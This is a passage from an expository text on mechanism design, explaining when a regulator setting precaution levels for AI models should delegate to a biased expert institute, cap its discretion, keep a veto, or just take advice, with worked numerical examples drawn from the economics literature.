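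The comparison doesn't depend heavily on squared loss. If both sides counted the size of a miss instead of its square, the categories would stay the same, because the midpoint would still be the regulator's best choice. At a bias of 0.1, the average miss would be 0.145 with advice and 0.1 with delegation. Delegation would still be better at every bias below 0.25, but no longer above it.

The assumption that too much precaution is as bad as too little is the least plausible one for AI, but delegation still beats advice here without it. Suppose both the regulator and the institute think a level that is too low is four times as bad as one that is too high by the same amount. An institute with a bias of 0.1 toward more precaution always errs on the high side, so the regulator's loss from delegating is still 0.01. If the regulator takes advice instead, some of its errors are on the low side, and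 its loss rises to about 0.06 even though it sets higher levels to guard against them. If the institute wanted 0.1 less precaution than the regulator, all its errors would be on the low side, and the loss from delegating would be 0.04, which is still less than the 0.06 from taking its advice.

Finally, the regulator must be able to set any level on the scale, because only then does the slightest disagreement make it want to adjust the institute's recommendation. *Optimally Biased Expertise* notes that when there are only a few options, a small disagreement isn't enough reason to override the recommendation, and in a yes-or-no decision advice can give the same result as delegation.

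## What limits should be set on what the expert may decide?

Full delegation leaves the regulator with an error of 0.1 in every case, and a ceiling on the institute's decision removes part of that error. The regulator might hope to do better with a subtler rule, such as averaging its own guess with the institute's report.

### Why every rule amounts to a menu

Suppose the regulator promises to set the level halfway between 0.5, its own starting guess, and whatever number from 0 to 1 the institute reports. The institute cares only about the resulting level, so it reports the number that brings that level closest to the one it wants. If θ is 0.5, it wants 0.6 and reports 0.7 to get it. If θ is 0.1, it wants 0.2, but the lowest level it can get is 0.25, so it reports 0. This rule has the same effect as letting the institute choose any level from 0.25 to 0.75. The regulator's average loss is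 0.015, which is half the loss from advice but more than the 0.01 from full delegation.

Any other rule works the same way. A rule assigns a decision to each report, and the institute will send whichever report leads to the decision it likes best. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing a menu, the set of permitted decisions. Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, credits this observation to Holmström. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit Melumad and Shibano (1991) with working out which patterns of decisions a menu can produce when θ is uniform and losses are squared. Wherever the decision rises smoothly with θ, it has to be the expert's favourite, and everywhere else it stays flat or jumps. No rule can therefore make the institute settle for θ + 0.05, halfway between its favourite and the regulator's, across a range of cases.

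### The best ceiling

Suppose the menu contains every level up to a ceiling c. When θ is below c − b, the institute picks θ + b and the regulator loses b². When θ is higher, the institute settles for c and the regulator loses (c − θ)². Averaging over all values of θ gives

loss = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

As the ceiling c rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The loss falls until c reaches 1 − b and rises after that, so the best ceiling is 1 − b. For any bias b up to 1/2, the loss at that ceiling is b² − (4/3)b³.

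When b is 0.1, the ceiling is 0.9 and restrains the institute in the top fifth of cases. It cuts the average loss in those cases from 0.01 to 0.0033, and the overall loss from 0.01 to 0.0087. When b is 0.3, the ceiling is 0.7 and restrains the institute in 60 per cent of cases. The loss is 0.054, compared with 0.07 for the best mediator, which was the best of the arrangements considered so far for this bias.

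| Bias b | Best ceiling | Cases where it binds | Loss with the ceiling | Full delegation | Advice, or deciding alone if advice is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 10% | 0.0023 | 0.0025 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.0087 | 0.01 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 40% | 0.029 | 0.04 | 0.061 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 60% | 0.054 | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.075 | 0.16 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

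The rule that the regulator should decide alone once the bias passes 0.289 holds only if it must delegate everything or nothing. If it can set a ceiling, it should give the institute some discretion until the bias reaches 0.5, when the institute would always pick the ceiling. A ceiling can also make delegation worthwhile when the regulator already knows a lot. When the regulator knows that θ lies between 0.4 and 0.7 and the bias is 0.1, its loss from deciding alone is 0.0075, less than with full delegation, but delegating with a ceiling of 0.6 lowers the loss to 0.0056.

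An institute that chooses the ceiling of 0.9 reveals that θ is between 0.8 and 1, and a regulator that knew only this would choose the midpoint, which is also 0.9. The regulator is therefore tempted to break its promise only when the institute chooses a decision below the ceiling. Under Ball and Gao's rule for other distributions, the ceiling should equal the average θ among the cases in which it binds.

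A ceiling that is too low does more damage than one that is too high. At 1.0 the loss is 0.0093, which is still better than with no ceiling. A ceiling of 0.8 is no better than having none, and at 0.6 the loss is 0.027, almost as bad as relying on advice. The best ceiling is also higher if the regulator fears too little precaution more than too much. If too little is again four times as bad, the best ceiling is 0.95 and the loss is 0.0090. A ceiling on precaution therefore offers little for AI models that might cause a catastrophe. A limit matters more when the institute leans towards too little precaution, in which case the limit is a floor.

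Jain and Roy explain why no other menu does better in the uniform example. The institute already leans upwards, so the regulator loses at least b² whenever the decision is at or above the institute's favourite. The only way to lose less is to push the decision below that favourite, and a single ceiling does this best. A floor would only raise decisions that are already too high. Forbidding a stretch of middle levels doesn't help either, because the institute chooses the lower edge in half of the affected cases and the upper edge in the other half. Its average error stays at 0.1, but the errors now vary, which adds g³/12 to the loss for a gap of width g. For example, forbidding everything between 0.4 and 0.6 would raise the loss from 0.0087 to 0.0093.

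A ceiling can also make other remedies unnecessary. In Jain and Roy's model, headquarters publishes a vague demand forecast when it cannot cap the regional manager's capacity choice. If it can set a cap, its expected loss falls by about 72 per cent and it does best to publish no forecast. Publishing a forecast becomes worthwhile again if it might reveal a conflict so large that headquarters would want to tighten the cap.

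### When the menu should have gaps

For squared losses, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) concluded in *Optimal delegation* that a single range is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. If the bias is constant and upwards, their conditions for this reduce to two.

The first concerns the cases in which the institute is free to choose. The probability density of θ, which measures how common each value is, must not fall too fast as θ rises. The limit is a proportional rate of 1/b, so when b is 0.1 the density may fall by about 10 per cent for each step of 0.01. If it falls faster, the regulator benefits from a small gap in the permitted decisions. More of the affected cases then lie in the lower half, where the gap pushes the institute down towards what the regulator wants, and this gain outweighs the loss from the scatter.

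The second condition concerns values of θ above the point where the ceiling starts to bind. A single range is best only if, for every such θ, the average of all higher values is no larger than θ + b. Otherwise the regulator would gain by adding one more option above the ceiling. The institute would switch to it only when it preferred a level above the midpoint between the ceiling and the new option, and in those cases the right level would on average be above the midpoint too.

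The earlier example of mostly ordinary models, with nine in ten close to 0.5 and the tenth close to 0.95, fails the second test. At θ = 0.55, the top of the ordinary group, the average of the higher cases is 0.95, far above the 0.65 that the institute wants. With a bias of 0.1, the best single range, which has a ceiling of 0.95, loses 0.0091 because the institute sets the level of precaution 0.1 too high for every ordinary model. A menu with only two levels, 0.5 and 0.95, does as well as advice did, with a loss of 0.0008. This menu amounts to a standard level of precaution plus an emergency power, and the institute can't choose anything in between.

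Gaps in the permitted choices also help when the expert responds too weakly to the facts. For example, an institute might want 0.4 when θ is 0 and only 0.6 when θ is 1. If it can choose any level, the regulator's loss is 0.053. If it can choose only 0.25 or 0.75, it picks the higher level exactly when θ is above 0.5, and the loss drops to 0.021. Ball and Gao report that Melumad and Shibano showed a two-option menu is best when the bias varies enough with the state.

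The best limits also depend on whether θ varies continuously. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) studies the case where θ can take only a few equally spaced and equally likely values. Suppose there are three kinds of model, which need 0, 0.5 and 1, and the institute's bias is 0.3. If the regulator offered exactly those three levels, an institute that found θ = 0 would want 0.3 and choose 0.5. The best menu is about 0.03, 0.57 and 1.03. The institute with θ = 0 is now equally far from 0.03 and 0.57, and takes the lower one. The loss is 0.002, compared with 0.072 for the best single range, which has a ceiling of 0.75.

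Under this three-level menu the institute never gets its favourite level, whereas under a ceiling it does in most cases. The top level is higher than the regulator would ever want, because raising it discourages the institute from choosing it for a middling model. If the institute's bias grows slightly, all three levels rise and none disappears. A regulator that sorts models into tiers is using this kind of menu, but the gain depends on the tiers matching real differences between models. If models were spread evenly along the scale, the gaps between levels would only add scatter.

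Some decisions have only a few options. If the regulator can only approve or refuse, removing either option leaves the institute nothing to decide, so the regulator cannot usefully limit the institute without taking the decision back. With three options, the regulator can remove the middle one. Anesi and Seidmann's example is a jury that dislikes ending without a verdict. If it is unsure whether the defendant committed murder, it may compromise on manslaughter. The judge therefore tells jurors to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. This prevents the compromise, so they acquit when the evidence on murder falls short.

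### How far the case for a ceiling extends

Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, drop squared loss and allow θ to follow any continuous distribution over a bounded range. Alonso and Matouschek's conditions for a single range become a special case. Amador and Bagwell's simplest test covers an expert who always wants more than the decision-maker, where the difference between the two sides' welfare depends only on the decision taken. A ceiling is best if it equals what the decision-maker would choose on average when it binds, high values of θ are at least as common as low ones, and the expert's welfare curves downwards at most twice as sharply as the decision-maker's. The uniform example with squared loss easily meets these conditions.

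They also consider letting the expert exceed the limit by going through a wasteful administrative procedure that burdens both sides equally. When both sides have squared losses, the conditions that make a plain range best without such procedures also make it best with them. In the running example, the regulator gains nothing by offering levels above 0.9 in return for extra paperwork. Only an institute with strong evidence would accept the paperwork, but the burden outweighs the value of the extra information.

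One application of the theory is to trade. Governments agree on limits before they know how hard their own industries will press for protection, and each then chooses a tariff knowing the pressure it faces. World Trade Organization members commit to maximum tariffs in this way, and many of them charge less than the maximum. The theory predicts this pattern, because the cap should constrain a government only when political pressure is high. The pattern is weak evidence for the theory, though, since governments might leave room below a cap for other reasons. *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority* (Bagwell and Amador, 2019) applies the same reasoning to the authority to negotiate tariffs under US laws since 1934. Economists have also used a related model to derive inflation ceilings for central banks.

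These results assume that the expert already knows θ. Ball and Gao reach a different result for an expert who has to work to learn it. The institute chooses how much effort to spend on tests, and more effort makes the tests more likely to reveal θ. If the tests fail, the institute knows no more than the regulator. When the institute's bias is small, the best menu has a ceiling and also a gap around the level the institute would choose if the tests failed.

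In the running example, that level is 0.6. Under a ceiling of 0.9 alone, an institute that skips the tests can pick 0.6, and learning θ reduces its own expected loss by 0.081. If the regulator also forbids everything between 0.4 and 0.8, an institute that skips the tests has to pick 0.4 or 0.8, and learning θ is worth 0.115 to it, over 40 per cent more. But if the institute would have done the tests anyway, the gap raises the regulator's loss from 0.0087 to 0.014. The gap is therefore worth having only if the regulator doubts that the institute would do the tests without it. Ball and Gao find that if information is very expensive to acquire, the menu may even include a level that both sides consider too high in every case. The institute would choose it only after finding that θ is very high, and having that option makes learning θ more attractive.

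### When the regulator doesn't know the bias

So far the regulator has known b exactly. Suppose instead that the institute is equally likely to have a bias of 0, and so share the regulator's goals, or a bias of 0.2. If the regulator knew which, it would impose no ceiling in the first case and a ceiling of 0.8 in the second, and its average loss would be 0.0147. It can't find out by asking, because a biased institute would claim to be unbiased.

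With squared loss, the best single ceiling for both kinds of institute is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, which here is 0.86. It reduces the loss from 0.02 with no ceiling to 0.0154. Not knowing the bias adds little to the regulator's loss. The ceiling is lower than the 0.9 that would be best for an institute with the average bias of 0.1, because large biases increase the loss disproportionately.

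The regulator could still try to separate mildly biased experts from strongly biased ones by offering a choice of menus, an approach Tanner (2018) studies in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*. The expert, who already knows his own bias, picks a menu before learning θ and must then decide within it. Menus that differ only in their ceilings don't separate the experts, since every expert with an upward bias prefers the higher ceiling. The decision-maker can make the higher ceiling less attractive to strongly biased experts by removing the middle of that menu. A mildly biased expert would accept this gap because he expects to use the low levels as well as the high ones. A strongly biased expert rarely wants the low levels, so he prefers a moderate range without a gap.

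The gap makes decisions more scattered, so the value of offering a choice depends on how much the decision-maker minds this. Tanner notes that the gap does her no harm if a miss counts only in proportion to its size. Tanner also proves that a decision-maker who is sufficiently averse to large misses should offer everyone the same ceiling, whatever the number of possible biases and their probabilities, while one who is less averse should offer the choice. Since a regulator of dangerous technology has reason to fear large misses, the single ceiling seems the better default. Regulators have offered choices elsewhere, as in US telecommunications, where regional telephone companies could choose between price caps and plans for sharing their earnings.

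### Keeping a veto

Instead of publishing a menu, the regulator could let the institute propose a level and keep the right to reject it. If the regulator rejects the proposal, a fallback decision takes effect. Dessein compared this veto with full delegation in the uniform example, holding the fallback fixed. As Mylovanov restates the result, full delegation is better whenever the bias b is at most (1 − p)/3, where p is the fallback. With a fallback of 0, meaning no safeguards, the veto helps only if the bias exceeds 1/3 and the decision-maker is not too averse to risk.

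With a fallback of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1, the institute can't credibly propose what it wants for models just above the fallback. If θ is 0.55, the institute wants 0.65. A regulator that could infer θ from this proposal would reject it, because 0.5 is closer to θ. The institute would rather ask for 0.75 than end up with 0.5, so the regulator can't trust a proposal of 0.75 either. The same problem affects higher proposals until they are high enough to be believable again. The two sides can settle into a pattern where the institute gets any level up to 0.5 or from 0.9 upwards, and nothing in between. The regulator's right to reject proposals creates this gap, which the regulator would never have chosen. An institute with θ between 0.6 and 0.8 asks for 0.9, and the regulator is just willing to accept, since the average θ of 0.7 is midway between 0.5 and 0.9. The regulator loses 0.015, 50% more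 than under full delegation.

Mylovanov lets the decision-maker choose the fallback, and shows that a veto can then match the best menu. In the example, the right fallback is 0.9. If the institute proposes 0.7, the regulator infers that θ is 0.6. Rejecting would give 0.9, which is further from 0.6, so the regulator approves. The institute gains nothing by proposing more than 0.9, because the regulator will reject the proposal and 0.9 will take effect. The fallback therefore works as a ceiling, and the loss is 0.0087.

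The two results are consistent. With a fallback of 0.9, Dessein's threshold is 0.1/3, or about 0.033, and a bias of 0.1 is above it, so his result also favours the veto. The results differ because the regulator is tempted to reject proposals it should accept when the fallback is moderate, but not when it is extreme. The smaller the institute's bias, the more extreme the fallback has to be, so a bias of 0.02 requires a fallback of 0.98. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, found another exception to Dessein's result. In his model, a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of disagreement if it deters the expert from carrying out poor projects and such projects are common enough.

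A veto with a well-chosen fallback requires less commitment from the regulator than a menu does. Under a menu, the regulator has to honour a choice of 0.7 even though it would prefer 0.6, whereas under the veto it approves 0.7 because the only alternative is worse. But it must give up the power to make counterproposals. If it could also impose 0.5 after a rejection, it would do so for every proposal between 0.5 and 0.7, and the institute would start exaggerating again. A regulator that can overrule freely is in an even weaker position.

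Many real vetoes have the wrong kind of fallback. Under one British procedure that Mylovanov describes, rules made under powers delegated by Parliament become law unless Parliament rejects them within 40 days. Rejection leaves the law as it was, which may be a moderate or an extreme fallback depending on the subject. The US Congress has sometimes designed the fallback. In the homeland security budget for 2006, it set aside $340 million for a system to track foreign visitors but held back $160 million until its committees had approved a spending plan. If an AI institute leans towards precaution, a veto based on Mylovanov's principle would impose strict safeguards automatically whenever the regulator rejected the institute's proposal. The regulator might resist this because it seems to punish disagreement, but the veto works only because rejecting a proposal leads to a result the regulator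 dislikes.

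## When is advice as good as delegation, or better?

In the uniform example, delegation beats advice because the regulator would slightly reduce any figure the institute gave it, and the institute would exaggerate to compensate. In some decisions the regulator can't make such a reduction, and in others it has another way to learn θ. Advice can then work as well as delegation, and sometimes much better.

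### Yes-or-no decisions

Suppose a regulator can only approve a model, which counts as a precaution level of 0, or refuse it, which counts as 1. It can't correct for the institute's bias by subtracting 0.1 from a recommendation. The regulator wants to refuse when θ is above 0.5. The institute, with its bias of 0.1, wants to refuse when θ is above 0.4, and it recommends whatever it would choose itself.

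If the regulator follows these recommendations, the institute always gets the decision it wants, so it never gains by lying. Following them is also the regulator's best choice. When the institute recommends approval, θ is below 0.4, and the regulator wants to approve every such model. When it recommends refusal, θ is between 0.4 and 1 and averages 0.7, which is closer to 1 than to 0, so refusing is better on average. One time in ten the regulator refuses a model it would have approved if it had known θ, but it can't tell which models those are. The decisions are the same as under full delegation, so the regulator's loss is also the same, 0.093. It would lose 0.083 if it knew θ and 0.333 with no advice.

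*Accept or Reject* proves that advice and delegation are equivalent in a model where a project is either good or bad and the expert sees only an imperfect signal of which it is. Letting the expert give more detailed answers makes no difference, because he would always pick the answer most likely to lead to the option he prefers.

In a yes-or-no decision, delegation is never better than informative advice. The two give the same result as long as the recommendation convinces the decision-maker. Take a bank whose loan officer earns a bonus on each loan that turns out well. Half the applications are good, a good loan earns the bank 1 and a bad one costs it 2, so without advice it would refuse them all. With the signals that *Accept or Reject* uses in its examples, the bank follows the officer's recommendations as long as his bonus is at most 3, three times its profit on a good loan. At a bonus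 of 3, he recommends 89 per cent of the good loans and 44 per cent of the bad ones, and the bank just breaks even by agreeing. If the bonus is any larger, the bank refuses everything. Delegating would then be worse than refusing, because the officer would make all the loans he recommends, and they would lose the bank money on average.

Advice and delegation can also be equivalent when a decision has more than two options. Deimen and Szalay describe two divisions of an organisation, one of which honestly reports what it infers from its observations, though not the observations themselves. The other division accepts the advice, so the informed division gets the decision it wants whoever has formal authority.

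### When the decision-maker knows something too

An expert who decides can't use what only the decision-maker knows. In the running example, suppose the right level also depends on how much the economy needs the model, which only the regulator knows, and that this moves the right level up or down by as much as 0.4, with every value equally likely. An institute with full delegation can't adjust for this need, so the regulator's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.063. If the regulator takes advice instead, it hears "low" or "high" as before and makes the adjustment itself, so its loss stays at 0.031.

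The regulator could brief the institute before handing over the decision, but it wants 0.1 less precaution than the institute does, so it has a reason to understate the need for precaution. The institute could therefore believe only a rough briefing, which would reduce the loss from delegation to 0.033, still slightly worse than advice. Advice is better only if the regulator's knowledge matters a good deal. If that knowledge could change the right level of precaution by at most 0.2, full delegation would lose 0.023 even without a briefing, and would beat advice.

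Asking for advice can be better than delegating when the decision-maker has evidence of her own. In *Accept or Reject*, the expert and the decision-maker each see their own signal between 0 and 1, and high signals are more common for good projects. In one example, the expert gains 1.8 from accepting a good project, the decision-maker gains 1, and both lose 1 from accepting a bad one. If good and bad projects are equally common, we can score her results as the share of good projects accepted minus the share of bad ones accepted. She scores 0.46 if she delegates everything and 0.50 if she relies only on her own signal. If she asks for a yes-or-no recommendation, she scores 0.59, accepting a project he recommends when her signal is above 0.375 and one he opposes only when it is above 0.875. She can raise her score to 0.61 by promising to accept on somewhat weaker signals of her own, because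 the expert then sets a higher standard for recommending a project.

A decision maker might prefer to delegate only when her own signal is inconclusive. The expert can then infer this from being given the decision, and he takes it into account. *Accept or Reject* proves that this arrangement leads to the same decisions as asking him for a yes-or-no recommendation, and that advice is strictly better once he can also give a middling answer. Requiring both of them to vote for a project does worse than either delegation or advice, because an expert who knows that she can still block the project votes for it more freely.

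However, according to *Accept or Reject*, Moreno de Barreda found that in the uniform example the expert's advice gets worse as the decision-maker's own signal becomes more precise.

### Asking several experts

Dessein's comparison involves one expert. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, studied a decision-maker who consults two experts, one after the other. They found that the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In that case, an extended debate with rebuttals can reveal all their information.

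Experts biased in the same direction can still be useful if they report at the same time. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, credit Krishna and Morgan with the simple rule of acting on the lower of the two reports. If two institutes with biases of 0.1 and 0.2 both find θ to be 0.5, and one reports 0.5, the other can't raise the decision by reporting more and doesn't want to lower it. Both therefore tell the truth, and the regulator loses nothing.

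This result can fail if the two institutes talk beforehand, because they can both report 0.6, which each prefers to 0.5, and neither has any reason to break the agreement. It can also fail if there are small measurement errors. When the readings differ slightly, each institute would rather the regulator used the higher one, so each is tempted to report a very high figure and let the other's reading decide. If both do so, the lower report is uninformative. Meyer and colleagues call their general version of the rule robust because a small discrepancy changes the decision only slightly, but their definition assumes that the experts don't expect errors.

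Experts with different leanings can help by reporting on different parts of a decision. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that two experts can then reveal everything, however strong their biases. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, illustrate this with a budget. Suppose the best division of 100 is 30 for education, 20 for the military and 50 for health care. A left-wing analyst wants 10 more for education, taken equally from the other two, and a right-wing analyst wants 10 more for the military, also taken equally from the other two. The policymaker takes the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure from the left-wing one, and gives the rest to health care. The left-wing analyst can't influence education, so he can only move money between the military and health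 care. He has no reason to favour either, so he reports 20. The right-wing analyst reports 30 for the same reason.

The policymaker needs to know the direction of each bias but not its strength. If the left-wing analyst would rather take the whole 10 from the military, he will report 15 instead of 20. The analysts can also submit figures that add up to more than 100, and the policymaker then needs a response that leaves neither better off for having lied. Ambrus and Takahashi proved that no such response exists if the biases are large enough and point in sufficiently different directions.

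*Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) applies the same idea to a single scale by splitting it artificially. Suppose the regulator divides its scale into 100 steps of 0.01 and gives each step a two-digit label. The labels run 00, 11, 22 and so on up to 99, then 01, 12, 23 and so on up to 90, then 02, 13 and so on. One institute reports only the first digit and the other only the second. Steps that share a digit in the same place are at least nine steps apart, so an institute that lies about its own digit moves the decision by at least 0.09. If each institute has a bias of 0.02, neither wants such a large change, and both tell the truth. The regulator's loss is about 0.000008, compared with 0.0004 if it delegated to one of them. It also doesn't need to promise anything, since it just sets the middle of the step that the two digits identify.

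Now suppose θ is almost exactly 0.02, on the border between the steps labelled 11 and 22. One institute reads it as just above the border and reports a first digit of 2, while the other reads it as just below and reports a second digit of 1. The label 21 belongs to the step from 0.92 to 0.93, so the regulator imposes nearly the maximum precaution on a model that needs almost none. Ambrus and Lu show that their method still works if the institutes usually see θ exactly and only occasionally make large errors. With small errors around the true value, the method needs a neutral mediator or a second round of talk, because institutes that see a value near a border no longer want to follow the scheme.

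In laboratory tests, a second expert helps, but less than the theory allows. In Lai, Lim and Wang's (2015) *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, two participants advised a third, the decision-maker, on a choice with two parts, left or right and up or down. The decision-maker generally identified the true state more often with two advisers than with one. Full revelation was common when each adviser shared the decision-maker's interest in one part regardless of what the other adviser did, and less common when that shared interest depended on what the other adviser did. Full revelation became much more common when each adviser could comment on only one part, because the advisers could no longer contradict each other. Vespa and Wilson (2016) ran a richer version of the game and found that advisers usually revealed only part of what they knew.

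### Evidence the expert can prove

Advice improves greatly if the institute can show its evidence and the regulator can check it. Gao (2019), in *Essays in Microeconomic Theory*, traces the study of this case to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, in which the expert can conceal information but can't misreport it.

The argument is known as unravelling. Suppose the institute wants θ + 0.1, and the regulator sets 0.5 whenever the institute shows nothing. An institute that finds θ is 0.8 wants 0.9, so it proves that θ is 0.8. Only an institute with θ between 0.3 and 0.5 gains by keeping quiet, because 0.5 is closer to what it wants than θ is. Once the regulator works this out, it takes silence to mean that θ is about 0.4 and sets that instead. Then only institutes with θ between 0.2 and 0.4 gain by keeping quiet, so the regulator takes silence to mean 0.3, and so on. In the end the regulator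 treats silence as proof that θ is 0, and the institute reveals everything. The regulator loses nothing, so advice beats any form of delegation.

Unravelling requires the regulator to know that the evidence exists. If half of all tests produce nothing, the regulator can't tell an institute with no evidence from one that is hiding some. With the same bias, the regulator then responds to silence with a decision of 0.48, and the institute hides its evidence when θ is between 0.28 and 0.48. This adds only about 0.0015 to the regulator's loss, while full delegation would add 0.01. Concealment would matter more if the institute could choose which results to show. If it ran forty tests and published the three most alarming, a regulator that knew the total would treat the missing 37 as reassuring, but one that didn't could easily be misled.

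The argument also fails if the regulator doesn't know which way the institute leans, because the institute might then be hiding either a high θ or a low one. And an institute may stay silent because its evidence is secret or expensive to present.

Partial checking can make even an extremely biased adviser useful. A chapter by Gao and Ian Ball describes a seller who wants to sell a product whatever its quality. The buyer can inspect only some of the product's features before deciding whether to buy. If the price is low enough, the seller can credibly point to the best feature, and the buyer inspects it and buys only if it is good. For some prices, the buyer and seller both gain from this advice.

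### Doubt about the expert's bias

Uncertainty about the bias can make advice better. Suppose the regulator thinks the institute is equally likely to want 0.1 too much precaution or 0.1 too little. The institute asks for the level it wants, and the regulator grants it. A request for 0.6 could come from an institute that found θ at 0.5 or from one that found it at 0.7, so the regulator's best guess of θ is 0.6 and it has no reason to adjust the request. An institute that wants less than 0.1 also asks for 0.1. It leans downwards and has θ between 0 and 0.2, so 0.1 is again the best guess. Requests have an upper limit of 0.9 for the same reason.

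The regulator loses 0.0087 without making any promise. That is less than the 0.01 it would lose under full delegation and equal to its loss with the best ceiling when it knows the bias is 0.1. *Accept or Reject* credits Ottaviani with finding that advice beats delegation when the decision-maker is uncertain about the expert's bias. In this example, though, the two possible biases have to cancel out. If the regulator believed the institute leaned towards precaution on average, it would discount every request and the institute would exaggerate again.

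An expert also has a reputation to protect when the regulator is unsure whether it is biased. An institute that leans towards precaution may ask for less than it wants this year so that the regulator trusts it next year. But an unbiased institute that finds θ at 0.9 may also ask for less, because a high request makes it look biased, and its advice is then less accurate.

Gao compares advice and delegation over two periods, with an expert who may be biased or unbiased. In the second period, the expert has no future reputation to protect, and the decision-maker does better by asking for advice than by delegating. In the first period, she should delegate if she thinks the expert is likely enough to be unbiased, and ask for advice otherwise.

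### Large biases, small uncertainty and linked decisions

A large bias, or little uncertainty about θ, favours deciding alone or delegating with a low ceiling, as the uniform example showed. *Accept or Reject* treats it as a general rule that delegation is a bad idea whenever advice conveys nothing. That rule holds for yes-or-no decisions, but in the uniform example full delegation is still worthwhile when the bias is slightly too large for advice to be useful.

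A regulator with two linked decisions can delegate one and ask for advice on the other. *Shared Control and Strategic Communication* (Alonso 2009) studies this arrangement between a firm's headquarters and a division. Two activities are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, as may be true of spending on computer systems and product variety. When headquarters delegates one of two complements, it sets the other partly in response to what it expects the division to do. This weakens the division's reason to misrepresent the facts, so its advice about the other activity becomes more informative. The better advice can outweigh the loss of control if the conflict of interest is mild and the division is tempted to overstate rather than understate. If the activities are substitutes, meaning that more of one makes the other less valuable, sharing control makes the advice worse,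 and the same party should control both.

| Condition | Arrangement it favours |
|---|---|
| Decision on a continuous scale, small known bias, nothing the expert can prove | Delegation with a ceiling |
| Yes-or-no decision, and the recommendation is convincing | Advice and delegation give the same result |
| Yes-or-no decision, and the recommendation is not convincing | Deciding alone |
| The decision-maker has important information of her own | Advice |
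| Several experts who see almost exactly the same facts and cannot collude | Advice from all of them |
| Evidence that the expert can prove and is known to have | Advice |
| Bias equally likely to go either way | Advice, which does as well as delegation with the best limits |
| Expert with a reputation to protect | Delegation if he is probably unbiased, otherwise advice |
| Bias larger than the standard deviation of θ | Deciding alone, or a low ceiling if the bias is below half the range of θ |
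| Two linked decisions that are complements, mild conflict | Delegating one and taking advice on the other |

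## Can it pay to choose an expert who disagrees with you?

If an institute already knows θ, the regulator only has to persuade it to use that knowledge well. In practice, institutes have to find out θ, and the regulator can't easily see how hard they try. The regulator then also has to give the institute a reason to do the research, and if it can choose whom to appoint, the expert who agrees with it may not be the best choice.

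### Why the right to decide makes an expert work harder

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal and an agent who both look for a good project among several that look alike. Each learns either everything about the projects or nothing, and more effort raises the chance of learning. A principal with formal authority picks her own favourite if she is informed. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly would be worse for her. The agent therefore has real authority only when the principal is uninformed.

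Suppose the regulator finds the answer by itself half the time. It values its own favourite response at 1 and the institute's at 0.8. The institute values its own favourite at 1 and the regulator's at 0.2, and learning the answer with probability e lowers its payoff by e²/2. If the regulator keeps the decision, the institute's work matters only in the half of cases where the regulator has learned nothing, so the institute chooses e = 0.5. If the institute decides, its work always matters, and it chooses e = 0.9. Delegating raises the regulator's expected payoff from 0.70 to 0.77.

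The regulator gives up control by delegating, so when both of them know the answer, it gets 0.8 instead of 1. If the institute's favourite were worth only 0.6 to the regulator, delegation would lower the regulator's payoff from 0.65 to 0.59, although the institute would work just as hard. Delegation also does little to motivate an institute that trusts the regulator. If the institute valued the regulator's favourite at 0.8, the right to decide would raise its effort only to 0.6, and the regulator would do slightly better by keeping the decision.

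A regulator can get some of this extra effort without giving up any rights, by being too busy to investigate. In the first example, a regulator that found the answer one time in ten would face an institute working at 0.9, and would get 0.75. But the institute won't share leads that would help such a regulator investigate, because whenever the regulator learns the answer, the institute gets 0.2 instead of the 0.9 it could expect from its own work. Once the institute has the right to decide, it gains by sharing those leads.

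Aghion and Tirole mention an exception in a footnote. Suppose the institute knows from the start of an option that is worth 0.6 to it but harms the regulator, such as refusing every model. If it has the right to decide, it can take that option without doing any work, so its effort falls to 0.4. The regulator should forbid the option.

### Taking away the comfortable choice

A regulator should sometimes forbid an option it likes, to give the expert more reason to become informed. Szalay (2005) studied an unbiased expert who has to pay to learn the state. On the precaution scale, an unbiased institute that knew nothing would set 0.5, and learning θ would be worth 0.083 to it. If the regulator forbids every level between 0.4 and 0.6, an uninformed institute expects a larger loss, so learning θ is worth 0.093. But the regulator shares the extra loss whenever the tests fail.

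A small bias makes this punishment less harmful to the regulator, who can then forbid the institute's favourite guess without forbidding its own, or at least without moving as far from its own. Under one of Ball and Gao's cost functions, with a fairly high cost of learning, an unbiased institute learns θ about 65 per cent of the time, and the regulator loses 0.0294. An institute with a bias of 0.036, barred from levels between about 0.42 and 0.65, learns θ about 70 per cent of the time, and the regulator loses 0.0287. This improvement of about 2 per cent is near the largest possible with this kind of cost function, according to Ball and Gao's calculations. The best bias for the regulator never exceeds about 0.045.

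Ball and Gao sort the best menus into three kinds. In the uniform example, a hollow menu, which has a ceiling and a gap, is best for any bias up to 1/4, whatever the tests cost. With a larger bias, the best menu may be an interval, a range with no gap, whose ceiling is below the level the institute would prefer without information. The third kind, a high-point menu, adds one extreme level to a low range. Ball and Gao construct cases where it is best for biases above 0.29 when learning is very expensive.

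### An adviser who wants to persuade

The gains are larger when the institute and the regulator expect different findings. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser who would agree with the decision-maker if both knew the facts, but who starts with a different opinion about what the facts probably are. The adviser can work to obtain evidence, which he can hide but not falsify.

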